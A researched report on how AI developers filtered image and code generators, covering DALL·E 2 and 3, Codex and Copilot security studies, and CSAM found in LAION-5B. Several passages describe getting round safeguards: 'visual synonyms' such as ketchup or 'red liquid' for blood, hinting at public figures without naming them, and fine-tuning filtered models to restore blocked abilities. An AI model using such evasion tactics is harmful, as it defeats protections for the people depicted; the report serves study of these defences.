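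OpenAI enforced the policy partly by blocking words. In June 2022, Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution* gave "shooting" as an example of a blocked keyword. Cybernetic Forests' *The Freudian CLIP* reports that DALL·E 2 at one time refused prompts containing "Soviet", and that it would draw men kissing men but not women kissing women. In the kissing example, as with the training data, a rule against sexual content restricted pictures of women more than pictures of men.

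*DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) gives OpenAI's early figures on the misuse that remained after these measures. By 18 May 2022, users had made more than 3 million pictures. OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those that users downloaded or shared publicly, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged pictures as violations. That is fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 pictures downloaded or shared publicly.

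These figures are a poor guide to what happened after the service grew. They describe a small group of hand-picked users who knew that OpenAI would close their accounts if they broke the rules. They also count only the violations that the system caught, and OpenAI didn't publish what share of all violations that was. OpenAI began inviting a million people from its waiting list in July, and its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reports more than 1.5 million users making over 2 million pictures a day by September.

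### Changing rules on faces

OpenAI changed its policy on faces several times in six months. During the preview, it asked users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces. The model also seems to have had some protection against copying real people. In *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, the LessWrong user Swimmer963 describes asking for screenshots from the television series *Firefly*. The pictures had the right lighting and scenery, but the lead actor was a different man who looked a bit like Nathan Fillion. OpenAI mentioned "advanced techniques" for preventing photorealistic pictures of real people's faces but didn't explain them.

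Later in the preview, OpenAI began to allow people to share realistic faces. The announcement, quoted on its forum under the title *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, also added two restrictions. DALL·E 2 would now reject uploaded pictures that contained realistic faces and attempts to draw any public figure, where previously it had rejected only attempts to draw prominent politicians. Both restrictions were still in force when the service opened to a wider public, as OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) confirms.

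The name filter and the rule on uploads protect different people. The filter can protect a film star, because the training data includes many captioned pictures of that person. It doesn't protect a schoolteacher, whose name the model probably can't link to a face. To make a fake picture of the schoolteacher, a user has to supply a photograph, so most people depend on the upload rule for protection. That rule has no close equivalent for text generators, because a user needs only a schoolteacher's name to spread a lie about them.

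In September 2022, OpenAI dropped the ban on uploading faces. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) cites an email to users saying that the company had built new ways to detect and respond to misuse. OpenAI also said that its filters had become better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022). OpenAI had made a similar change when it dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, replacing a restriction on access with monitoring. Competition may also have played a part. Stable Diffusion had come out the month before, and PetaPixel pointed out that it had almost no safety filters.

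### Hidden words in the prompt

Reweighting had undone only the bias the filter added. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a further technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI applied it when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, as in "firefighter". In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The company didn't give a baseline figure or explain how the technique worked.

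DALL·E 2 apparently added words to the end of some prompts without users being told. Users worked this out by asking for a sign without specifying its text, so that the added word appeared on it. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says", and according to a New Scientist article in the AI Incident Database, DALL·E 2 drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE".

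The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* objected that adding words to prompts left the real cause, the training data, unchanged. That is true, but changing a prompt takes little time or computation, while changing the training data means retraining the model. OpenAI added the words to reduce bias, not to prevent misuse, but it soon used the same step to remove people's names from prompts.

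### DALL·E 3 and visual synonyms

OpenAI reconsidered the balance between recall and false positives when filtering training data for its next image generator. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower filters for the types it cared about most, such as graphic sexual and hateful images. Loosening the broad filters gave the company more images to train on and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women.

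The drawback was that early versions of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual pictures, so OpenAI had to rely more on checks outside the model. DALL·E 3 worked inside ChatGPT, which could refuse a request. Classifiers checked the conversation, blocklists caught particular words, and another classifier checked the finished picture. The system card for *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, OpenAI's 2026 image generator, still describes checks on requests, uploaded pictures and results.

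ChatGPT also rewrote each prompt before DALL·E 3 received it. It added detail to vague requests and removed the names of public figures, so a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii became one for "a political leader" doing so. Rewriting sometimes spoiled innocent requests. In one test, a prompt about tiny potato kings came back with a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman standing among the potatoes.

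OpenAI tested its safeguards against generating images of public figures on 500 prompts from early users that were likely to produce such images. With the final safeguards, about 0.7% of the prompts still produced a picture of a public figure. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system blocked another 29%, and the rest produced pictures without any public figures. Red-teamers could still get a picture of a known person by hinting at who it was without naming them.

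That trick is similar to the *visual synonym*, a harmless word that produces a picture resembling something forbidden. OpenAI had already described visual synonyms in the system card for DALL·E 2, using the example of a horse asleep in a pool of ketchup. In *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter article from April 2022, Fawzi reports that a request for a man with blood all over his shirt produced no picture, but the same request with ketchup did. Red-teamers used "red liquid" in the same way with DALL·E 3.

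A filter on training data can't do much to stop someone from asking for a horse in ketchup and getting what looks like a picture of a dead horse. As Cybernetic Forests points out, a model that has learned about horses and about ketchup can combine the two without ever having seen an injured horse. A prompt filter does no better, because it can't reasonably ban the word "ketchup". This problem is more specific to images than ordinary rephrasing is, since a story about a horse in ketchup would be strange but wouldn't read as a story about a dead horse.

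An output filter has a better chance of catching unsafe images. OpenAI first trained one for sexual content on pictures labelled by whether their prompts seemed unsafe. This worked badly because unsafe prompts often produced safe pictures, so the researchers cleaned up the labels with a Microsoft tool that examines images directly. The filter also missed pictures in which only a small part was offensive, so they made training examples by pasting part of a sexual picture into a harmless one. They also pasted parts of harmless pictures into other harmless pictures, so that the filter wouldn't simply learn to detect pasting.

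With these changes, and with the classifier checking three sections of each picture, recall on pictures from early users rose from 73.5% to 93.9%. On a separate test set, the false positive rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. On a set of 64 especially hard pictures, the number caught rose from one to 50. Better training thus improved both recall and the false positive rate, whereas moving a threshold improves one at the expense of the other. But at 2 million pictures a day, an output filter that misses 6% of sexual pictures and blocks one harmless picture in ten would still make many errors.

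An early version of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 also sometimes produced suggestive images for prompts that asked for nothing sexual, such as one about two men chasing a woman. This was most noticeable in images of women. When the output filter caught such an image, the system generated it again, steering away from whatever had triggered the filter. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate of suggestive images fell to 0.7%.

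Concern about political deception had prompted many of the rules, but OpenAI reported in October 2023 that it had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse of DALL·E 2 for disinformation over the previous year. The bans may have worked, propagandists may have preferred other tools, or OpenAI may have missed the misuse. The red-teamers did find that DALL·E 3 could make convincing pictures of events that never happened, especially if they asked for grainy security-camera footage. Sexual images of real people soon became the more pressing concern. In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found ways around DALL·E 3's safeguards that let users make violent and explicit pictures. When explicit fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread the following month, Jones called them an example of the abuse he had been worried about, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft AI Engineer Says Company Thwarted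 Attempt To Expose DALL-E 3 Safety*.

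## Codex and Copilot: insecure code and early malware tests

OpenAI introduced Codex in July 2021, nine months before it previewed DALL·E 2. The company worried mostly about deliberate misuse of its image generator, but with Codex it worried more about honest programmers accepting faulty code because it looked right. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) call over-reliance on the model's output one of its key risks. They reached this view after testing how a criminal might use Codex.

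### Malware tests in 2021

Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs. It was also poor at writing injection payloads, text that an attacker enters into a website to make its server run commands. But it could easily write code to encrypt every file in a folder and its subfolders. Ransomware does this to lock a victim's files until the victim pays, although legitimate backup software may need much the same code.

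The researchers also asked Codex to find security flaws in software. It did worse than even rudimentary static analysis tools, which scan a program's text for known mistakes without running it. It was no better than ordinary language models at writing phishing messages. It rarely recommended malicious software packages. But criminals sometimes publish such packages under misspelled versions of popular names, and when a user began to type one of these names, Codex completed it.

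As with GPT-3, the researchers consulted threat analysts and monitored online forums. They found plenty of enthusiasm for code models but no discussion of using them for malware.

Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex could write some harmful code but did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", because criminals already had tools that worked at least as well. They saw one possible exception in *polymorphic* malware, which keeps changing its code so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. A model that can write the same program in many ways might help with that. They thought rate limits and monitoring could manage the threat for a while, but might become less effective as models improved.

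The paper gives few numbers for these tests, and OpenAI was assessing its own product, so it is hard to tell how useful Codex could have been to a determined attacker. But the conclusion fits the paper's broader finding that Codex was still limited to fairly short and simple programs.

### Why careless reliance looked worse

To see how Codex's buggy training data affects users, the researchers wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 programming problems. They then gave Codex other problems to solve, each preceded by three worked examples that were either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, even when the prompt told it to write correct code. The difference was greater for larger models. Codex may therefore give its worst suggestions to programmers who have already made mistakes and so need the most help.

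In another test, the researchers used Codex to generate about 30,000 samples of code for setting up encryption. They counted only settings that experts agree people should generally avoid, such as keys that are too short. Codex used such settings in a significant fraction of cases, and larger models were not clearly better.

Criminals had reason to misuse Codex only if they lacked a better tool, but any programmer in a hurry might rely on it too much. The researchers were especially concerned about novices, and warned that over-reliance could get harder to prevent as models improved, because people check a tool less carefully when it is usually right. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a later user study which found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

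### Rating the hazards

In July 2022, OpenAI set out a more systematic way to compare these dangers. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) adapted a method used for safety-critical systems, in which engineers list the ways a system might cause harm, estimate how severe and likely each one is, and decide which risks to reduce. In a podcast interview about a week later, Brundage, a co-author of the paper, ranked code generators as less worrying than text or image generators.

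The method normally assumes that engineers know what their system can do and how it fails. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the researchers tested its capabilities first. Codex could usually keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It could write a single function but had trouble designing a program with several modules, and it did badly when parts of a program had to run at the same time. It was much better at standard machine-learning code, which is common in public examples.

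The researchers then gave each hazard a number for severity and a letter for probability. A *catastrophic* hazard (1) could cause death or irreversible environmental damage. A *critical* one (2) could put several people in hospital or cause serious errors that affect many people. *Major* (3) means an injury or serious error affecting a few people, and *minor* (4) means no long-term harm. Each combination leads to a decision:

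| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Senior management decides | Acceptable with review |
| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Senior management decides | Senior management decides | Acceptable with review |
| 3: major | Unacceptable | Senior management decides | Senior management decides | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
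| 4: minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

In one of the paper's examples, a programmer uses Copilot to improve a program that contains a bug. Copilot adds more faulty code, and the finished program puts its users' security and privacy at risk. The researchers rated this hazard 2B (critical and probable), which is unacceptable on this scale and requires stopping operations and fixing the problem immediately.

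They proposed three controls: scanning code with security tools, training the model not to make malicious suggestions, and documenting its limitations. With these controls, they lowered the rating to 2C, which means senior management must decide whether to accept the risk. The severity stayed the same because the controls make a security hole less likely but don't reduce the harm it would do.

The change from B to C was an estimate. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet established how much each control reduces a risk. On this scale, a small difference in judgment greatly changes what the company should do, so a manager would want to know how the researchers chose the letter.

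The worst use they considered was a hostile government or political group describing an aerospace or weapons system and having Codex write part of the system's software. They rated this 1E, meaning catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could only handle narrow, tightly specified tasks. The rating did not depend on whether anyone would want to do it.

The proposed controls for this hazard, rate limits and a restriction on generating helper functions, lowered its rating from 1E to 3E. This is odd, since a rate limit would normally make an event less likely, not less severe. The change also didn't affect the decision, because both ratings are acceptable with review.

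A rating based on what a model can't do becomes outdated when the model improves. If building weapons software with a code generator went from improbable to occasional, the hazard would become unacceptable even if its severity stayed the same. The researchers therefore recommended continuously evaluating Codex's capabilities.

### Copilot's vulnerable suggestions

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reports the first large test of Copilot's security, done outside OpenAI in August 2021, while Copilot was still in technical preview. The researchers started with a list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness from MITRE, an American non-profit. For each kind they could test, they wrote three unfinished programs in which an obvious completion might contain the weakness. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each program and checked the results by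 hand or with CodeQL, a static analysis tool.

Across the main experiment and two smaller ones, the researchers used 89 scenarios and obtained 1,689 valid programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable. In the main experiment, 44% of programs were vulnerable, including 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs. Copilot's top suggestion, which a hurried programmer would probably accept, was vulnerable in 24 of 54 scenarios. When the task was to store passwords, Copilot often used MD5, which is no longer secure.

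One of the smaller experiments concerned *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. The researchers wrote 17 versions of one prompt. With the basic version, 6 of Copilot's 25 programs were vulnerable. When the file already contained a secure database function, none of 18 programs were vulnerable, compared with 17 of 18 when it contained an insecure one. Adding the words "in a secure manner" didn't help, as 10 of 25 programs were vulnerable. The samples are small, but the difference between the results with secure and insecure functions is too large to put down to chance. It also agrees with OpenAI's finding that Codex tended to continue in the style of whatever code it was given.

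The 40% figure doesn't show how much of Copilot's everyday output was insecure, because the researchers deliberately chose risky situations. They also didn't compare Copilot with human programmers on the same tasks, which Brundage thought was the fair comparison. And they counted a program as insecure only if it had the particular weakness they were testing for.

### Have newer models improved?

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven developers, covering three generations from each. Every model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 tasks in five programming languages. The prompts didn't mention security. The researchers ran every program twice, once to check whether it completed the task and once with an input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

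Every developer's newest generation of models produced more programs that both worked and withstood the attack than its oldest did. But the share of programs that worked at all also rose, sometimes just as fast. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working code 69% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 94% of the time. The share that was also secure rose by about as much, so the share that worked but was insecure hardly changed and was 28% for the newer model. Among the newest flagship models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share of working but insecure code, at 13%.

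Some newer models also made mistakes that older ones had avoided. In one task, earlier models used a simple text search, while the latest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek used more powerful pattern matching, which an attacker could exploit to use up the computer's resources. Almost every model also failed to prevent *log injection*, in which an attacker adds a line break to an input to forge an entry in a program's records.

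Veracode, a company that sells security software, is more pessimistic. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) puts the average pass rate on its security tests at 56% and finds virtually no improvement across more than 100 models. According to its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the best model in its summer tests was GPT-5.5, with 68%, lower than the 72% Veracode (2025) had reported for GPT-5 Mini the previous autumn.

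The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because an average over the whole market can stay flat while some developers improve. Veracode also tests only four kinds of weakness (*Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, 2026), including log injection, which almost no model handles. Veracode sells protection against insecure code, so it has a commercial interest in bad news, though this doesn't make its figures wrong. Fadilpašić's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (2026) reported slow progress in October, with Claude and GPT-6 in the lead.

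The choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, describes a study of four models on 200 tasks, funded by the security company Checkmarx. Between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw in question. In tests by Santos de Moura and colleagues, about 66% of the programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the same four models, both worked and were secure. It would therefore be a mistake to read the difference between Copilot's 40% from 2021 and a figure from 2026 as a trend.

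Writing secure code is harder still on larger tasks. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents, which can edit a whole project and run it to check their work, on 186 tasks from real open-source projects. With the best combination of agent and model, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of the solutions worked, but only 11.8% of all solutions both worked and were secure. About four in five working solutions therefore had a security flaw. These figures don't show that agents do worse than people, because the researchers chose features that human programmers had originally written with a security flaw. The agents often repeated a kind of mistake that people had already made.

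Asking a model for secure code helps only to a degree. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that more than 13% of the code from leading models was still vulnerable when the prompt asked for security and included guidelines. The researchers then used a program to find better standing instructions, which reduced the rate of weaknesses by up to 48% without making the code less likely to work. Developers could apply this method to existing models immediately, so at least some of the remaining flaws seem avoidable.

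### Limits suited to code

The hazard analysis divides controls into those that developers could use immediately and those that needed more research or money. Rate limits, which are in the first group, make it harder to generate thousands of variants of a malicious program, and unusually heavy use can alert the developer to a problem. Rate limits do almost nothing to prevent insecure code, because a programmer who accepts a single bad suggestion can create a security hole.

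Documentation is aimed at honest users. Copilot's documentation advised them to use it with testing, security tools and their own judgment. Khlaaf and colleagues also suggested highlighting generated code and adding delays between suggestions, to make programmers less likely to fall "asleep at the wheel". These measures depend on somebody reading the code, and a warning to check it is of little use to someone who can't read it. Zhao and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of respondents practised *vibe coding*, which means describing a program in ordinary language and barely reviewing the result.

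Security scanning depends less on the user's attention. It is a kind of output filter, and it suits code well because bug-finding software existed long before Codex. But its recall can be poor. In one set of Copilot programs described by Santos de Moura and colleagues, CodeQL found the weakness in 18% of samples, while manual inspection found it in 74%. If the manual inspection was right, CodeQL's recall was at most about 25%. Pearce and colleagues also used CodeQL for most of their scenarios, so their estimate may be too low. Running a program against an attack is more reliable, but somebody has to write a suitable attack for each task.

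The software libraries that generated code uses can also be a safeguard. Santos de Moura and colleagues looked at programs that check whether a digitally signed message is genuine. In Go, 73% of the working programs were insecure, mostly because they didn't specify which signing method to accept. In Python the figure was 4%, because the usual library won't run unless the programmer specifies one. A library like this protects against careless mistakes whether a person or a model writes the code, and it does so without anyone having to judge what the user intends.

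### Why OpenAI didn't filter the training data

OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from DALL·E 2's training data, but it didn't remove insecure or dangerous code from Codex's. Chen and colleagues mention removing buggy and insecure code as a starting point for future work. Khlaaf and colleagues list removing certain software libraries only as a long-term control. These include libraries that could help with deepfakes, surveillance or attacks on unknown security flaws.

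The main obstacle was probably recognising what to remove. Insecure code is harder to spot than nudity in a picture, because it looks much like secure code and a fragment may be safe in one program and dangerous in another. Chen and colleagues point out that most people find it very hard to write code without bugs, so OpenAI couldn't easily have paid people to produce a clean dataset. It would have had to rely on automated analysis, and a scanner that misses three quarters of the flaws would leave those in the data.

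Code for attacking computers might be easier to identify, but much of it is dual use, and a model trained without examples of attacks might be worse at preventing them. Removing a library by name wouldn't be enough, because programmers can refer to it by another name, so Khlaaf and colleagues proposed training classifiers to detect such evasion.

OpenAI also had less reason to filter out attack code than to filter images. Its tests suggested that Codex gave criminals little help, so filtering would have had large drawbacks and prevented little misuse. An unfiltered image model, by contrast, could already produce the pictures that OpenAI wanted to prevent.

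### Copied code and licences

Copyright gave developers a different reason to control what a code generator produces. Much public code is open source, so anyone may reuse it on certain conditions, which often include crediting the author. A model that reproduces such code without the credit may put its user in breach of the licence, and the user may not know where the code came from.

GitHub responded with an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. OpenAI's removal of duplicate pictures from DALL·E 2's training data also addressed a model's tendency to reproduce what it learned, but GitHub's filter acts only on the output. The filter isn't a security measure, since original code can also contain vulnerabilities.

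Chen and colleagues at OpenAI thought copying was rare, citing a study in which less than 0.1% of generated code appeared to match the training data. They say the matches were common expressions that occurred repeatedly in that data. A rate of 0.1% would still produce a thousand matches in a million suggestions. The figure also covers only code that looks identical, and a matching filter may miss a copy with a few changed names.

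That distinction became central to a lawsuit that software developers filed in 2022 against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over the use of their code to train Codex and Copilot. A judge dismissed most of their claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. The developers' appeal concerns an American law against removing copyright information, such as an author's name, from a work. The question is whether the law applies only when the copy is identical to the original, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*.

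If only exact copies count, blocking them would remove much of the legal risk. If near copies also count, AI companies may need a broader filter, or may have to track where their training data came from. Miller and Robertson (2026), in *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies*, report that the developers bringing the claim faced a sceptical panel at the February 2026 hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges also asked how they should draw the legal lines. The court had not ruled by May 2026.

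## Stable Diffusion: an image model anyone can download

In August 2022, while OpenAI was still admitting people to DALL·E 2 from a waiting list, the start-up Stability AI released a rival image generator, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, researchers from the company Runway and from LMU Munich led the work. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, wrote that one crucial difference from DALL·E was that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home.

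Stability AI staged the release, but only for about two weeks. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported on 18 August that just over a thousand researchers had received the code the week before. The public release followed on 22 August. The model leaked between the two releases, and according to ActuIA, people used the leaked copy to make pornography and nude pictures of celebrities, particularly on the forum 4chan.

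The download included an output filter. Boykis (2022) explains that after Stable Diffusion made a picture, the filter converted it into the numbers that CLIP uses to represent what a picture shows, then compared these with the numbers for unwanted concepts. If they were too close, the user got a black image. Boykis triggered the filter while trying to make a picture of dolphins.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described this filter as "included by default" and told users they could easily adjust it. Stability AI also offered a paid online version with content filters, but people who ran the model themselves could run it without filters, as The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an all-around improved version* notes. The choice of training data therefore mattered more than it did for DALL·E 2.

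### Abuse images in LAION-5B

The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad cross-section of LAION-5B, a dataset compiled by the non-profit LAION with funding from Stability AI. LAION-5B contains the web addresses of more than five billion pictures rather than the pictures themselves, so anyone training a model downloads the pictures from those addresses. Each entry also has a caption and scores, including one for how likely the picture is to be sexual or otherwise unsafe. LAION had tried to exclude child sexual abuse material with keywords and a classifier.

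In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that some child sexual abuse material had got into LAION-5B. David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies the misuse of technology. People had suspected this for some time, but researchers are not legally allowed to search for such images, so nobody had measured the problem.

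Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, interviewed Thiel about how the team searched the dataset without viewing any of the pictures. The researchers started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe. They sent the pictures' web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection then checked the matches. Next, the researchers searched the dataset for pictures similar in content to the confirmed ones and ran those through PhotoDNA too. In the first segment they examined, 27 matches led to 2,773 more results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The researchers also used a classifier designed to recognise abuse images that nobody had yet catalogued.

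The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the team examined more than 32 million entries. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reported that the team found 3,226 suspected abuse images, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The confirmed images make up about one in six million of the whole dataset's entries. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the addresses the team checked no longer worked, and those images may still have been online when developers trained their models. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the dataset contained two to five times the number the team had found.

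LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had compared the dataset's entries with more than 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported. Removing only these links would have let anyone compile a list of abuse images by comparing the two versions, so LAION also removed tens of millions of harmless entries to hide them (LAION, 2024).

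LAION's figure of 2,236 limits only the number of exact copies of images that the organisations already knew about. LAION matched exact fingerprints, which change if somebody resizes or crops a picture, and no list of known images can reveal one that nobody has reported. LAION therefore went too far when it called the figure an upper bound and said it refuted claims that the dataset had linked to many thousands of abuse images. But its conclusion that current filters alone were not reliable enough seems sound, as does its advice that anyone who builds a dataset from the web should use the organisations' lists.

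Withdrawing the dataset did not affect models already trained on it. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of which users had trained further to make explicit pictures. In Fortune (2023), Thiel urged legitimate websites to stop offering versions that lacked safeguards and that people often used to make abuse images.

Child sexual abuse images can also appear in the data used to train tools meant to prevent such material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports finding several in NudeNet, a collection that researchers use to train nudity detectors.

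### Children, pornography and Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stable Diffusion did not need abuse images in its training data to be able to generate them. An image model can combine things it learned separately, as DALL·E 2 did with horses and ketchup, and the first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on pictures of children and on pornography. According to Thiel's report, the abuse images in the training data probably also had some influence, though not necessarily a drastic one, and images that appeared repeatedly could reinforce the likeness of particular victims. Checking a dataset against lists of known abuse images is therefore worthwhile, but it does not remove the model's ability to combine the two subjects.

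Stability AI had confronted this a year before the Stanford report, when it removed sexual pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that for an open model the company had to "get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" (not safe for work), according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

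The filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0 was strict. LAION's classifier scored each picture from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be unsafe, and the model card hosted by Microsoft lists a threshold of 0.1, which it describes as conservative. LAION later used a threshold of 0.45 to produce a version of its dataset without most of the sexual pictures. Almost all the abuse images that LAION matched had scored above 0.95, so the filter, used a year before anyone had counted those images, should have caught most of them too.

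Many users were angry. Some called the filter censorship and thought the choice belonged to the person running the model. One, quoted by Artnet News, asked what had happened to "being a snapshot of the internet". Another complained in Creative Bloq that the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". Users also said the new model was worse at drawing people. They were unhappy that it was worse at imitating celebrities and named artists too, but the filter didn't cause this. Mostaque attributed it to a change in how the model processed text, according to Fortune (2022).

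Stability AI relented within weeks and released a new version. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) lists the changes as more data, more training and "less restrictive dataset filtering". Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion 2.1* attributes the new version's better pictures of people to the looser filter, though the extra data and training may also have helped.

OpenAI later loosened its filter in a similar way for DALL·E 3, but unlike Stability AI, it could compensate with checks outside the model. Researchers later showed that even the filtered 2.x versions of Stable Diffusion could produce sexual content.

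### Would removing children work better?

Mostaque's other option was to remove pictures of children from the training data. Child-safety organisations have since recommended keeping such pictures out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether this would stop models from generating child sexual abuse images. They filtered out children rather than sexual content partly because "a person under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

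A developer first has to find the pictures of children in the dataset. The researchers tested more than 20 automated methods on pictures that people had labelled by hand. The best method detected 93.9% of the pictures with children, but also flagged 35% of those without. Even this method would miss millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. A concurrent study reported 99% detection, but on an easier test that included only pictures whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family".

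The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on two datasets, of 2.3 million and 34 million pictures. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on a filtered version, keeping the other settings the same. The filter removed about 27% of each dataset but left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller one and 519,000 in the larger.

Testing the models on abuse images would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers asked the models for a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. People then judged whether each picture matched the request. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The researchers calculated how many attempts would bring that chance to 95%.

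The filtered models needed 12 attempts with the smaller dataset and 9 with the larger, or 9 and 7 when a program improved the prompts automatically. Needing 12 attempts means that between a fifth and a quarter of single attempts succeed. The filter made the task harder, but a dozen tries wouldn't stop anyone determined to make such a picture. It also gave weaker protection with the larger dataset, so it may protect commercial models, which are trained on billions of pictures, even less.

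The filter had a clearer effect on apparent age. Children in the unfiltered models' images looked between seven and eight years old on average, while those in the filtered models' images looked about 15. The filtered models had become much worse at depicting young children, although a sexual picture of a 15-year-old is still an abuse image.

Most of this protection disappeared once the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children. With the larger dataset, the fine-tuned model needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one, and with the smaller dataset it needed one more. The children looked younger again, about 10 or 11. Filtering also made no measurable difference when the researchers adapted a model to depict one specific child, which matters because many victims are real children whose photographs are online.

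A better detector wouldn't solve this. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Sprigatito, a Pokémon character from a game released a few months after the model. They couldn't get the model to draw Sprigatito by describing it. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, it drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives limited protection to a model that stays on its developer's machines and none to a model with open weights. The second conclusion is well supported for people willing to fine-tune a model or use one that somebody else has fine-tuned. It may understate the effect on casual users, who would probably choose a model that needs less work. That preference could explain why *Video Deepfake Abuse* found less sexual use of filtered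 versions of Stable Diffusion.

The glasses are an imperfect stand-in, as the researchers acknowledge. Some of the pictures of children that the filter missed may have included glasses, so the model may already have seen the combination. Sexual images are also more complex, and the experiment didn't cover poses or pictures without faces. The researchers also tested filtering the training data on its own, whereas a company that keeps its model private would normally add prompt and output filters.

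Filtering also had side effects, as OpenAI's filter had when it removed pictures of women. It made mothers look older with both datasets and made the model worse at drawing playgrounds with the larger one. A filter with fewer false positives fixed some of these problems but caused new ones. OpenAI had once gone further and trained a version of GLIDE on data without any people. Its researchers couldn't get that model to draw a person, but few customers would want an image generator with that limitation.

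### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, has monitored AI-generated ones since 2023. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that IWF found 4,586 realistic AI-generated images in 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images it recorded that year. Of the AI-generated images, 97% showed girls, and 23% fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 15% of other abuse images.

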